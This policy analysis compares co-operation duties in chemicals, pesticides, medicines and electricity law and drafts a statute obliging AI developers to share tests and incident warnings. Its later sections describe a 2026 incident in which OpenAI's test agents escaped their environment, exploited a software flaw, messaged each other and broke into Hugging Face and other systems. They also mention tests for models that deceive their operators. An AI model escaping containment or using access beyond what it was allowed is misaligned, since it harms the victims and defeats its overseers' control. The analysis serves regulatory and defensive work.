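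REACH also covered tests that nobody had run yet. Until June 2018, companies whose chemicals were already on the market when the rules began exchanged data in forums. If a forum lacked a study, one member had to carry it out for all of them, and ECHA chose that member if they could not agree. A company that refused to share an animal study could not register its own product until it shared the study. It also faced national penalties, which article 126 requires to be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive" (reachonline.eu's *TITLE-XIV*).

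The regulation limits the antitrust risk by confining the exchange to technical data. Companies must not discuss production capacity, sales volumes or market shares.

### How ECHA measures effort

A dispute that ECHA (2017) decided in February 2017 shows how much the agency relies on correspondence. The newcomer wanted a letter of access, which would let it rely on the tests behind an existing registration. ECHA listed 26 exchanges, of which these mattered most:

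| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 30 October 2015 | The newcomer asks for the price |
| 2 November 2015 | The lead company, which handles the registration for the others, quotes prices for different tonnages |
| 11 December 2015 | The newcomer asks how it calculated them and gets no reply |
| 9 February 2016 | The newcomer asks again, and the lead company promises details by 15 February |
| 26 February 2016 | After another reminder, the lead company sends a new price, divided into studies, dossier and administration; the newcomer asks for the cost of each study |
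| 10 May 2016 | The newcomer warns that it may go to ECHA |
| 27 May 2016 | The lead company says it is waiting for a quotation for extra tests |
| 30 June 2016 | The lead company promises to send the information that day |
| 6 July to 12 October 2016 | The newcomer sends six more reminders and telephones, without success |
| 24 October 2016 | The newcomer files its claim |

ECHA decided in the newcomer's favour. An EU rule of January 2016 entitles newcomers to a breakdown that justifies each cost and links it to the data the law requires. Three undefined categories did not meet that standard. The lead company's excuse about extra tests contradicted its own email of 26 February, in which it had described the new price as already including them. The lead company could have itemised the other studies in the meantime. It had also ignored the newcomer for almost four months before the claim.

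ECHA took only four months to give the newcomer permission to use the tests, and it did not need to decide whether the price was too high or whether the lead company was dishonest. The tribunal in *Lake Lanoux* might have called the lead company's conduct an abnormal delay.

A company can also fail in its duty to co-operate by not answering an argument. In ECHA's *Decision on a dispute related to the sharing of data* (2021), two companies had agreed to let an independent expert determine whether their substances were similar enough to share data. The data owner then insisted on a contract clause about the purity of the newcomer's samples. The newcomer objected that the expert should decide what evidence was needed. The owner kept repeating its demand without addressing the objection, and ECHA held that the owner had kept the talks from moving forward. ECHA was generous to the newcomer, which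 had itself taken almost nine months to answer one message. ECHA mentioned the dates in its summary of the facts but did not discuss the delay.

Companies have a strong incentive to keep records and respond to ECHA, because if one side sends no evidence, ECHA considers only what the other has supplied.

ECHA's published tables list 131 decisions between October 2010 and January 2024, and claimants won 88 of them. They won 8 of 23 in 2010–2013 and 43 of 59 in 2017–2018. The right to itemised costs probably contributed to this rise, since ECHA based many of the later decisions partly on a missing or late breakdown, although the rise began before 2016. Companies had filed nearly 90,000 registrations by the 2018 deadline, so very few negotiations ended in a formal ruling. The threat of a ruling may have persuaded owners to settle, but some small companies may have paid what the owner asked.

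Winning a decision also does not guarantee access. Claimants won 28 decisions from 2019 to January 2024, but ECHA closed 14 of these cases without giving final permission because the claimant did not prove payment or the dispute ended in some other way. Some of these claimants may have settled privately, while others may have found even a share of the cost too high.

### Joint data on pesticides

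In the United States, a company cannot sell a pesticide until the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) registers it. The agency sometimes needs new data before it will let an existing pesticide stay on the market. It then notifies every company with a registration for that pesticide. The U.S. Code's *Registration of pesticides*, part of a statute known by its initials as FIFRA, sets out what follows:

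1. Within 90 days, each company must show that it is taking steps to obtain the data. Companies may agree to produce the data jointly or share the cost.
2. Companies that tell the EPA they have agreed to do so get 60 days to settle the terms. After that, any of them can start binding arbitration.
3. The EPA can suspend the registration of a company that does not secure the data, refuses to take part in the negotiation or arbitration, or ignores the result. The suspension takes effect 30 days after the company receives notice, unless it complies or someone affected requests a hearing.

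FIFRA lets a company that distrusts its rivals pay for its own studies instead of testing jointly. But once a company has chosen to share, it puts its product at risk if it abandons the talks. Congress offered a similar choice when it ordered a review of older pesticides. Under the relevant section of the U.S. Code (2011), each company had to either promise to supply the missing data itself, or offer to share the costs of a company that had made that promise and accept arbitration over the amount.

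Newcomers can also use data that a rival has already given the EPA. The original company has exclusive use of its data on a new active ingredient for ten years. Otherwise, a newcomer can rely on data up to 15 years old if it offers to pay. If after 90 days the two companies have not agreed on a price or a way to set one, either can ask for an arbitrator. An owner that refuses to take part loses its right to payment, and a newcomer that refuses loses its registration. The EPA does not delay the newcomer's registration while the companies settle the payment.

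### Trade secrets and arbitration in the Supreme Court

Congress needed two attempts to make these rules work. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Thomas v. Union Carbide Agricultural Products Co* (1985), a 1972 law let newcomers use rivals' data in return for payment. But the EPA had to set the price if the companies disagreed, and it could not use trade secrets without the owner's consent. Companies went to court over which data were trade secrets, and new registrations "ground to a virtual halt". In 1978 Congress removed the trade-secret exception for health, safety and environmental data and sent price disputes to arbitrators. Large manufacturers had negotiated the arbitration compromise with groups representing the newcomers.

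The manufacturers still challenged the new law. In *Ruckelshaus v Monsanto* (1984), Monsanto argued that the government was taking its property by letting competitors rely on data that had cost it more than $23 million. The Supreme Court agreed that trade secrets can be property, which the government may not take without compensation. It accepted that helping newcomers to enter the market was a legitimate public purpose. Whether there had been a taking depended on what the law had promised when Monsanto submitted the data:

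| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law promised | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 1972 | No guarantee of confidentiality | No taking |
| October 1972 to September 1978 | Confidentiality for designated trade secrets | A taking; Monsanto could claim from the government whatever arbitration failed to cover |
| After September 1978 | Use by others on the statutory terms | No taking |

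A year later, in *Thomas*, 13 companies argued that Congress had given arbitrators powers that belong to judges. The Supreme Court upheld the scheme because Congress had created the right to payment, the companies had joined the registration system voluntarily, and arbitration was a practical way to spread the cost of information about dangerous products. Courts could also still set aside an award for fraud or other misconduct. The Court did not decide whether the statute gave arbitrators too little guidance on price. Companies have disagreed over whether the owner of the tests should receive a share of what they cost or of what the newcomer gains by entering the market sooner.

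The two cases suggest that Congress could require AI developers to share future test results on terms it announced in advance. It would have more difficulty with results developers had already given to CAISI, the government's testing centre, under a promise of confidentiality. The reasoning in *Monsanto* also depends on the company's choice to accept the conditions in return for a registration. In *Horne v Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court refused to treat permission to sell raisins as a comparable benefit, and contrasted raisins with dangerous pesticides. A developer would argue that its model was an ordinary product, and the government would point to its dangers. Compelled disclosure also raises a free speech question.

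### The failure of shared drug-safety programmes

Some medicines are so risky that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allows their sale only with safeguards such as certified pharmacies or regular pregnancy tests. A 2007 law required the makers of a brand-name drug and its generic copies to run these safeguards through a "single, shared system", so doctors and pharmacists would have only one programme to learn. The FDA could waive the requirement if the burden outweighed the benefit, or if a generic company could not get a licence for a patented or secret part of the brand's programme.

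The brand company had a strong reason to delay, because a generic normally could not enter the market until the shared programme was ready or the FDA granted a waiver. The companies had to agree on how to divide costs, protect confidential information, vote on changes and share liability if the programme failed. These were all legitimate matters to negotiate, so it was hard to tell stalling from caution. The law forbade brand companies from using the safeguards to block or delay generics, but it set no deadline for agreement, provided no arbitrator and gave generic companies no express right to sue.

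In January 2012 the FDA told Reckitt Benckiser, which made the brand-name opioid addiction treatment Suboxone, and several generic companies to create a shared programme for the tablets. The generic companies complained that Reckitt was obstructing the work. In February 2013 the FDA approved two generics with a programme that did not include Reckitt. Drug buyers brought an antitrust suit that relied partly on the alleged obstruction. In 2014 a federal judge dismissed that part of the case because antitrust law seldom obliges a company to help its competitors, and it was up to the FDA to pursue any breach of the drug law.

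Some brand companies also refused to sell samples to generic companies, citing the restrictions in their own safety programmes. Generic companies need the samples to compare their products with the brand. By 2018 the FDA had received more than 150 inquiries from generic companies having trouble getting samples.

Shared programmes were easier to set up when the companies were already selling their drugs. The makers of isotretinoin, an acne treatment that causes birth defects, have run one since 2006, and more than 20 companies joined a programme for long-acting opioid painkillers in 2012. Every company needed the programme to keep selling its drug, and none could use the talks to keep the others out of the market. But a shared programme can fail for everyone at once. When the isotretinoin makers moved to a new website in December 2021, many patients temporarily could not get their medicine.

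In December 2019, Congress allowed a generic company to use its own programme if the safeguards are comparable, unless the FDA finds that only a shared one will work. Congress also gave generic companies a right to sue for samples. If the brand company has not delivered enough on commercially reasonable terms within 31 days of a proper request, a court can order it to do so and to pay the generic company's legal fees. If the brand company had no legitimate business reason for the delay, the court can also order it to pay up to its entire revenue from the drug during that period.

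Congress largely gave up on forcing the companies to build a joint programme and relied instead on a right to obtain a specific item by a fixed date.

### Help in an electrical emergency

After a blackout across the north-eastern United States in 1965, American electricity companies set up a council to write reliability standards. The council is now the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). Compliance was voluntary for almost four decades.

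On 14 August 2003 about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. High-voltage lines run by FirstEnergy in Ohio had sagged into trees, and the company's alarm system had failed. An American and Canadian task force found that FirstEnergy had broken several of the industry's policies, including one that required it to warn neighbouring systems of the emergency. NERC, the industry body that set those policies, had no power to fine the company. The task force's leading recommendation was to make reliability standards mandatory.

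Congress authorized binding standards in 2005, and the first 83 took effect in June 2007. Like FINRA, NERC writes rules for its industry under a public supervisor. That supervisor, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), approves the standards and can review penalties. The maximum fine was originally $1 million per violation per day, and inflation adjustments have since raised it above $1.5 million.

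A standard for transmission network operators is the closest of the rules discussed here to a duty on AI developers to help each other respond to incidents. It requires an operator to assist others in its area "if requested and able", provided the one asking has already carried out its own comparable emergency procedures. An operator may refuse if helping is physically impossible or would breach safety, equipment or legal requirements. It must also tell other operators that it knows are affected about anything on its network that could cause an emergency.

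Operators could easily disagree about what "able" means during a power failure. A reliability coordinator, an organisation that monitors a whole region, can settle this by issuing instructions that operators must follow unless one of the same exceptions applies. Regulators can later examine whether a refusal was justified.

A duty to co-operate cannot create spare capacity. More than 200 people died in Texas during the winter storm of February 2021, when the state could import little electricity because its grid has few connections to the rest of the country and some of its neighbours were also short of power.

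The United States has had no blackout on the scale of 2003 since the standards became binding, though better equipment may explain part of that. Serious failures still occur. In September 2011 about 2.7 million customers in the south-west lost power, and investigators found that operators had not shared enough information about their networks. FERC later approved a $12 million penalty against one of the utilities. Earlier, a Florida company had agreed to pay $25 million over a 2008 blackout. The best-known penalties concern planning and operation rather than refusing to help a neighbouring utility, so they are weak evidence that fines make utilities help each other.

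If the electricity rules had applied to AI developers, they would have helped at some points in the incidents of 2026. Once Hugging Face had started its own emergency procedures, it could have asked a developer for a model that would analyse the attack. The developer would have found it hard to justify refusing a verified victim because of an automatic filter. OpenAI would also have had to tell Services Australia about the Medicare breach soon after discovering it in August. The rules would not have revealed the source of the Hugging Face attack any sooner, because OpenAI itself did not know it.

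### The four duties compared

| | Duty | Fallback rule | Enforcer | Sanction | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals, EU | Make every effort to share tests and costs | The newcomer may use the tests for a share of the cost | ECHA; national courts for payment | Loss of control over the tests; national penalties | Claimants won 88 of 131 decisions by January 2024 |
| Pesticides, US | Take part in talks and arbitration over shared data | An arbitrator sets the terms | EPA | Suspension or loss of registration; an owner of existing data can lose payment | In use since 1978, after an earlier version caused deadlock |
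| Medicines, US, 2007–2019 | Run a single safety programme | The FDA may allow a separate one | FDA | None aimed clearly at stalling | Long delays, until Congress loosened the duty |
| Electricity, US | Assist another operator if asked and able | A regional coordinator gives instructions | NERC, under FERC | Fines per violation per day | Binding since 2007; no US blackout as large as that of 2003 |

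The fallback rule explains much of the difference. ECHA can give a newcomer the tests that its rival withheld, and a pesticide company that boycotts arbitration harms only itself. Before 2019, a brand-name drug company that stalled kept the market to itself for as long as the FDA hesitated to grant a waiver. The drug rules also required more co-operation, because running a safety programme together takes years of joint decisions, while sharing an existing study is a single transaction.

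### Incident reporting in nine industries

In many industries, companies also learn from one another's failures through a third party. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) compares reporting systems in nine American industries, including nuclear power, aviation, rail and healthcare. It finds that a single system rarely works well for both learning and punishment, because people who fear a fine don't report incidents.

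Aviation uses a voluntary reporting system run by NASA, which does not regulate airlines. NASA removes names from the reports, and the aviation regulator generally cannot use them to punish anyone. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975. The railway regulator copied it, also with NASA in charge, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some later left because they thought it ineffective. NASA's neutrality was therefore not enough to make the model work for railways. Wei and Heim attribute aviation's success partly to the regulator's early efforts to involve the industry.

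The aviation system would probably not suit AI. AI developers compete intensely and have been reluctant to share technical details. AI also causes harm in many different industries, so the relevant information is spread among far more organisations than in aviation. Aviation's other voluntary programmes rely on trade unions, which hardly exist in AI.

In research that Wei and Heim cite, laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced complaints of identity theft by about 10%. But some states exempted encrypted data, and companies used the exemption even when thieves had also taken the key. In states that closed this loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by 13%. AI developers would have a similar incentive to exploit gaps in a reporting law, such as an exemption for incidents during tests.

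The comparison also supports reporting events in which nobody was hurt. In one hospital study, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. Most reporting categories in American state AI laws require actual harm, so these laws would miss most such events. Wei and Heim found that reporting systems for near misses are usually voluntary, and that experts agree on not punishing people who report their own. A horizontal duty backed by heavy fines could therefore discourage the reports from which competitors learn most, unless lawmakers also created a protected channel for near misses.

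The study mainly concerns harm to people and their rights, and treats security incidents separately. The Hugging Face attack fell into both categories, so a reporting system would have needed to share information about the agents' behaviour widely, but details of the unpatched software flaw with far fewer people.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

A test on one company's benzene is good evidence about another's because the substance is the same. Even chemical companies dispute whether their products match, as in the 2021 decision. Two AI models differ much more, so one developer's results may reveal little about a rival's model. A chemical study is more like a test method, which any developer can run on its own model, or a report of a flaw in software that several developers use.

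Chemical studies also stay useful for longer than AI tests. REACH lets other companies use a study without payment after 12 years, and FIFRA requires payment for up to 15. An AI test can become too easy, or miss the newest dangers, within months. Under FIFRA, companies must wait 90 days before they can ask for an arbitrator, and an AI test could lose most of its value in that time. AI legislation could copy another part of FIFRA, which lets newcomers use the data straight away while the price is still in dispute.

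A chemical does not change after registration, but a developer can retrain a model, give it new tools or alter its safeguards every few weeks. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) cites research in which established methods from aviation and medical devices found hazards in machine-learning systems, but needed continuous monitoring after release to remain workable. A duty to share one report before release would therefore miss much of the danger. The EPA's power to demand new data on products already on sale is a better model, provided the regulator uses it as soon as a product changes significantly.

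Electricity companies have more reason to help each other than AI developers do. Neighbouring network operators mostly hold regional monopolies, so they seldom compete for customers, and a failure on one network can spread to the next within minutes. An AI developer may gain customers from a rival's accident. It is like a brand-name drug company when a newcomer needs its test results, and like an electricity company only when the same attack threatens both it and a rival.

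The largest difference is that most countries do not license AI models. ECHA and the EPA can keep a product off the market, which gives even a large company reason to respond to its rival. The European Commission can also order an AI model off the market, but there is no duty between rival developers for it to enforce. In the United States, a developer needs no general federal licence to release a model, so a regulator would have no registration to suspend. A fine of $1 million, the maximum in California's current law, would cost a large developer far less than a month's delay.

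## Drafting a statutory duty and testing it

Companies that ask for regulation tend to ask for duties they could perform without talking to each other. In September 2026 OpenAI urged Congress to require testing protocols, independent assessment, incident reporting and evaluations before release, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. A developer could comply with all of these while its rivals learned nothing. The argument for a mandatory horizontal duty has four premises:

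1. Some safety information is useful to rival developers.
2. Developers share too little of it.
3. A law can specify what they must share.
4. The gain from sharing exceeds the cost.

### What rivals could use

Felstead expects cross-testing to expose blind spots that only one laboratory has, and shared incident reports to stop laboratories from repeating each other's mistakes. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, and each learned of weaknesses in its own, which supports the first point.

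But sharing could also give every developer the same blind spots. Suppose five developers each have a different test for deception, and each test misses one deceptive model in five. A developer that relies on its own test misses 20% of them. If it runs all five tests, and their errors are independent, it misses about one in 3,000. Real tests miss some of the same models, so the gain would be smaller. But if the developers save money by agreeing on a single test, they all miss the same 20%.

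A law should therefore encourage developers to use their rivals' tests as well as their own. This is difficult because a company that can use its rivals' tests has less reason to pay for its own. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes sharing information only with developers that contribute it, which gives each developer a reason to keep producing some. The law should also forbid developers to train models on shared tests, because a model can learn the answers to a test without becoming any safer.

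### How much developers share now

*FLARE-AI* (2026), a survey of how organisations handle reports of flaws in AI systems, found little evidence that developers pass such reports to competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, similarly reports that developers have detailed records of their own systems' failures, but nobody has a record covering the whole industry.

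Some sharing may happen out of public view. The Frontier Model Forum's members exchange information under a private agreement, and Felstead notes that few details are public. Developers also disclose a good deal voluntarily. On 24 July 2026, OpenAI promised a technical report on the Hugging Face attack but gave no date (Fortune, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, 2026). It published a long report on 26 August, which no law appears to have required. So the evidence suggests that developers share flaws too little and incidents too slowly. There is less evidence about test methods, many of which are already public.

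### A hub instead of direct contact

A central hub could pass on warnings without any contact between competitors. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposes a co-ordinator within the US government that would collect evidence of dangerous model capabilities and send important reports to agencies and companies able to respond. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, recommends a dedicated organisation similar to the information-sharing centres that banks and electricity companies already use. Either hub would have the same advantages over direct contact as a regulator that forwards reports.

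A hub is probably better than direct contact for routine warnings. But it can forward only what it receives, and most American railway companies stayed out of their industry's voluntary reporting system. Insurers could also pool data on AI failures, but *Underwriting the Agent Economy* notes that they have historically kept data to themselves when it helped them set prices in new markets. So a hub still needs a law that makes developers report to it.

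The law would also have to require the hub to pass reports on to other developers. Under the proposed AI Incident Reporting Act, developers of the most advanced models would have seven days to report dangerous incidents to the Commerce Department. According to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*, the department could share reports with intelligence agencies and the police. It apparently would not have to warn other developers. An intelligence agency might prefer to keep a flaw secret and exploit it, which is a reason to make the hub independent.

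Some co-operation needs direct contact. OpenAI and Hugging Face compared stolen credentials and discovered that they were investigating the same attack, and a victim may need help from engineers as well as a warning. The best arrangement is therefore a hub for test results and general warnings, with direct contact between a developer and any organisation its model has harmed.

### What a statute can specify

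Many of the experts O'Brien and colleagues interviewed thought existing definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague. A vague definition can lead companies to report everything for fear of liability, or to hold back reports that might fall outside the law's protection. Drafters can avoid some of these problems by tying the duty to an event that engineers can observe, such as a model gaining unauthorised access to a computer system.

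In the United States, constitutional protection of free speech also limits what the government can make companies say. In *NetChoice v Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked a California rule requiring online businesses to report on how their services might expose children to harmful content. The court thought the rule was probably unconstitutional because it made companies give opinions on a contested subject. The state's argument that the reports were confidential did not persuade the court. A month later, the same court blocked a rule requiring social media companies to report how they define and handle hate speech and disinformation.

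Courts are more lenient when the government requires companies to disclose plain facts about a product. The leading case, *Zauderer v Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), concerned advertising, and lawyers dispute how far it extends beyond that. But car makers have long had to report safety defects to a federal regulator. A duty to report which test a developer ran, the settings and the score should be fairly safe from legal challenge, and much safer than a duty to explain why a model threatens humanity.

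### Leaks, lost tests and small firms

Every additional recipient makes a leak more likely. If ten companies receive a description of an unrepaired flaw, and each has a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is almost 10%. The hub can reduce this risk by sending the full description only to the software's maker and telling everyone else how to protect themselves. In early July 2026 OpenAI blocked the vulnerable functions in its copy of JFrog's software within about a day of finding the compromise. Other developers could have done the same without knowing how the attack worked. Still, a skilled attacker can sometimes work out a flaw from the advice.

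Kolt and colleagues warn that a duty to disclose test results could also lead some developers to test less rigorously. They recommend a safe harbour against liability that arises from reporting. This would ease developers' fear of prosecution but not of embarrassment, so the law would also have to require the tests themselves.

Small firms might have to follow rules that large ones had written for themselves. A revenue threshold would exempt small firms from the duty. According to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026), the draft Act's $500 million threshold would cover companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. But those companies would still have the most influence over which tests became standard, and the plastic-conduit case showed that an industry can use a safety standard to exclude a competitor. A public authority should therefore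 approve the list of tests after hearing from outsiders. Smaller developers should also receive warnings without having to contribute, because a flaw in shared software threatens them too.

The benefits of warnings seem likely to outweigh these drawbacks, because a warning takes little effort to send and a developer can act on it immediately. The case for sharing test results is weaker, since nobody has shown how much developers can learn about one model from another's results.

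### A draft duty

The draft below combines a testing rule with an incident rule. The figures are illustrative. Other sections of the statute would define a "covered developer", perhaps by revenue and AI spending, and set up the hub as an independent public office staffed at all hours.

> 1. Within ten working days of finishing a listed safety test, a covered developer shall deposit the test method with the hub. It shall add the result once it uses or sells the model. On request, the hub shall give this material to any covered developer that has made its own deposits. The recipient shall pay the depositor a fair share of the cost. If they cannot agree on a sum within 30 days, an arbitrator shall set it, and the recipient may use the material in the meantime.
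>
> 2. A covered developer shall warn the hub within 24 hours of having reasonable grounds to suspect that its model has entered another organisation's computer system without permission, or that a flaw other developers probably share has defeated one of its safeguards. It shall warn the owner of any such system by the same deadline, and send the hub and the owner a fuller account within 14 days. The hub shall promptly warn everyone whom the flaw may expose.
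>
> 3. When the hub circulates technical traces of an attack, each covered developer shall search its records within 24 hours and report any match. It shall also give any victim verified by the hub whatever help it safely can. A developer that disputes what it must do shall follow the hub duty officer's instructions and may appeal afterwards.
>
> 4. Recipients shall show the material only to named safety staff, and shall not use it to develop products or train models. The hub shall send details of an unrepaired flaw only to the software's maker, and protective advice to everyone else.
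>
> 5. Anyone who should have received material or help may complain to the regulator, which decides whether a developer has complied. A court hears appeals. The regulator may order the developer to comply and fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. It may not fine a developer for an incident on the basis of that developer's own timely warning.

Most of the parts already exist in other laws:

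| Part | Testing rule | Model for it | Incident rule | Model for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A finished test | Law of the sea: states must communicate their assessments | Grounds to suspect a break-in or a shared flaw | *Corfu Channel*: Albania must have known of the mines |
| Act | Deposit the method and result | EU chemicals law | Warn, search records and help | US electricity standards, except for the search |
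| Deadline | Ten working days | The 31-day limit for medicine samples | 24 hours | California's limit when lives are in danger |
| Recipient | The hub, then developers that contribute | The reciprocity rule of Kolt and colleagues | The system's owner, the hub and anyone exposed | The 1986 nuclear accident convention |
| Confidentiality | Named staff; no use in products | Clauses in private contracts | Full details only to the software's maker | Usual practice in computer security |
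| Fallback rule | An arbitrator sets the price | US pesticide law | The duty officer gives instructions | Regional electricity coordinators |
| Decision-maker | A regulator, then a court | The EU chemicals agency | The same | US electricity regulation |
| Sanction | An order, a fine of up to 3% of turnover, and loss of access to others' tests | EU AI Act for the fine; US pesticide law for the loss of rights | An order and the same fine | EU AI Act |

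Most of these steps leave a dated record. A duty this specific also carries little antitrust risk. The legislature should announce the terms before developers run the tests, to limit trade secret claims.

The words "probably share" are a weak point because they require a developer to judge its rivals' systems, which invites disputes and possibly a free-speech challenge. A list of widely used software would be clearer but would not cover new flaws in the models themselves.

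An American state might adopt such a duty before Congress does. The original FRONTIER Act would very likely have prevented this, but Lau and colleagues relay a report that Representative Trahan is revising the bill to override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one.

### The penalty needed to deter a refusal

Suppose a developer saves c by refusing to comply, the chance of a regulator finding it in breach is q, and the penalty is p. The expected penalty is q × p, which deters refusal only if it is greater than c, so p must exceed c ÷ q. If refusing saves $50 million and the chance of a finding is 30%, p must exceed about $167 million.

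| Maximum penalty | Amount | Average cost of refusing | Enough to deter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cap | $1 million | $300,000 | No |
| 3% of a $20 billion turnover | $600 million | $180 million | Yes, at the maximum |
| 3% of a $2 billion turnover | $60 million | $18 million | No |

The $1 million cap would fail even if every refusal came to light, because a developer that refused would still be $49 million better off. A maximum fine of 3% of turnover would deter the largest company only if the regulator were willing to impose at least 28% of that maximum. For a company with a turnover below about $5.6 billion, even the maximum is too low. A turnover-based fine would therefore do little to deter a laboratory that spends billions but sells little, and a fine based on its AI spending would work better.

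Daily fines can also reach the necessary level. At $1 million a day, the maximum for most violations of the FRONTIER Act, a refusal would have to last 167 days to reach it. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to maintain ways to shut down their models, would allow up to $2 million a day, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’*. At that rate, the refusal would have to last 84 days. But a daily fine is little use against a late warning, because the violation may last only a few days.

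The calculation leaves out several things that affect a real decision. A developer gains immediately from refusing but may not pay the fine for years, so p may have to be higher. Bad publicity and the loss of access to rivals' tests also discourage refusal. So would the criminal penalties that, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the FRONTIER Act would allow for some failures to comply. An order to hand over the material reduces what the developer saves, since refusing then only delays the handover.

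The chance of discovery also depends on the regulator. Under the Great American AI Act, licensed auditors would check large developers every six months with full access to records, staff and systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). If audits doubled q to 60%, a penalty of about $83 million would be enough. Better detection has another advantage over larger fines, which may frighten engineers out of looking for problems.

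Finally, the calculation leaves out the harm to everyone else. A refusal that saves a developer $50 million might expose hospitals to billions in losses, or it might expose no one to any loss. The formula shows what would change the developer's decision, but it doesn't measure how serious the breach was.

### The Hugging Face attack under the draft

The incident rule might have applied from 26 May 2026. Around then, according to OpenAI's technical report, an internal team noticed that agents had internet access they should not have had. The agents had obtained some of that access through a flaw in JFrog's software, but it is not clear that the team knew this.

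The grounds for a warning were stronger by 27 June, when OpenAI's responders had traced an alert to agents that were using the software to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The draft would probably have required a warning by the next day, eight days before OpenAI told JFrog about a flaw, and other developers could then have checked their own copies of the software. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face got out through a different flaw, and the draft would not have stopped OpenAI from resuming its tests on 7 July.

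The draft would then not have helped until the attack was over, because OpenAI did not know that its agents had escaped again. Hugging Face knew of an attack by 16 July. It would probably not have been a covered developer, so it would have had good reason, but no duty, to send its evidence to the hub. If it had sent the traces that day and they had included the name of OpenAI's server, OpenAI would have had to search for a match by 17 July.

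An early match could have let OpenAI stop its tests before its own servers were taken over on 19 July. It could also have removed most of the five-day gap between the two companies' public statements, which The Record pointed out in *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

Hugging Face could also have asked for help with its investigation. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* reports that the models that refused to analyse its logs were Anthropic's Fable 5 and an earlier Opus model. Once the hub had verified Hugging Face as a victim, Anthropic would have had to look for a safe way to let the company use a model. But the draft sets no deadline for help, and Hugging Face did the work within hours using a model it had downloaded, so the rule would need a deadline of a few hours to make much difference.

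The draft's clearest improvement would have come after the incident. On 28 July OpenAI announced that its agents had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the incident. It said it would keep notifying the services' owners, but it could choose when. Under the draft, each owner would have had a right to a warning within 24 hours of OpenAI having grounds to suspect the entry. Hugging Face and the hub would have received a fuller account by early August, about three weeks before OpenAI published its report.

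### A refusal to share a test result

Suppose Developer A finishes a listed test on 1 March, and it shows that A's newest model often deceives its operators. A must send the hub the test method by 15 March, along with the result if A already uses the model. A sends neither, so the hub has nothing to give Developer B when B asks for the material.

A might offer the regulator three excuses:

- The result is a trade secret. This should fail, because the draft already limits who may see the material and what they may do with it.
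- A changed some of the questions, so it did not run the listed test. The answer depends on how carefully the authority has defined each test. If small changes are enough to escape the duty, every developer will make them.
- The model is still in development. This succeeds if nobody at A uses the model for ordinary work. A would still owe the method, but could keep the result until launch day.

The draft lets developers withhold test results for an unreleased model because the results could reveal their plans to competitors. Competitors may therefore see the worst results only after the public has begun to use the model.

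The case also shows that the EU's chemicals rules do not transfer fully to AI. The chemicals agency can let a newcomer rely on an existing study because the owner has already submitted it to register its own product. But if a developer deposits nothing, the hub has nothing to release, so the regulator would have to order A to hand over the material and fine it for the delay.

Before the regulator can act on a withheld test result, it must learn that the test took place. B cannot complain about a result it doesn't know about, so the 30% chance of a finding may be too optimistic. If the chance were 10%, a penalty would have to exceed $500 million to deter a refusal worth $50 million to A. That $500 million is close to the maximum for a company with a $20 billion turnover. Auditors who can read A's records would help the regulator discover such tests.

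A could avoid the problem by never running the test, since the draft requires developers to share tests but doesn't require them to run any. The testing rule therefore needs a separate vertical duty to test, like the one the EU imposes on developers of the riskiest models.

### A developer abroad

The draft would protect foreign victims better than it would bind foreign developers. A developer covered by the law must warn the owner of a system wherever that system is. If the draft had been American law in August 2026, OpenAI would have had to tell Services Australia about the Medicare breach by about 12 August, but it waited until 10 September. Services Australia could have complained to the American regulator without a treaty or a claim between governments.

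Making a foreign developer warn others is harder. A statute can cover every company that offers a model in the country, as the EU's AI Act does, and a regulator can bar a company that disobeys. A ban would hurt a developer that sells subscriptions there, but would have little effect on one that publishes its model free for anyone to download. GLM-5.2, the model that Hugging Face used to investigate the attack, came from Z.ai, a company in Beijing. An American regulator could fine Z.ai, but might never collect the money, and could not recall the copies already in use.

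China's rules on unpublished software flaws might also prevent Z.ai from complying. The draft could treat a warning to the software's maker as compliance, which those rules allow, but other developers would then depend on the maker to tell them.

The American government might in turn object to sending warnings to China. Tom's Hardware notes that US export controls kept Anthropic's Fable 5 offline for 18 days in June 2026, and officials that worried about a model may not want a foreign rival to learn where American systems are weak. The hub would need the power to withhold dangerous details from some recipients. That would weaken the promise that developers receive as much as they contribute, giving foreign companies less reason to join. A channel between governments, such as the one the United States and China have announced, might carry the most urgent warnings instead.

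### An attack that spreads within hours

A 24-hour deadline is too long for some attacks. Willison recounts that the agents went from running code in one small part of Hugging Face's systems to controlling several clusters of its servers in under 13 hours. OpenAI's timeline for 19 July shows that the first alert came at 12:03 UTC, agents had full control of one of its server machines by 15:59, and staff began stopping the tests at 17:37. Under the draft, OpenAI could have waited until around noon the next day to send the hub its first warning and still have complied.

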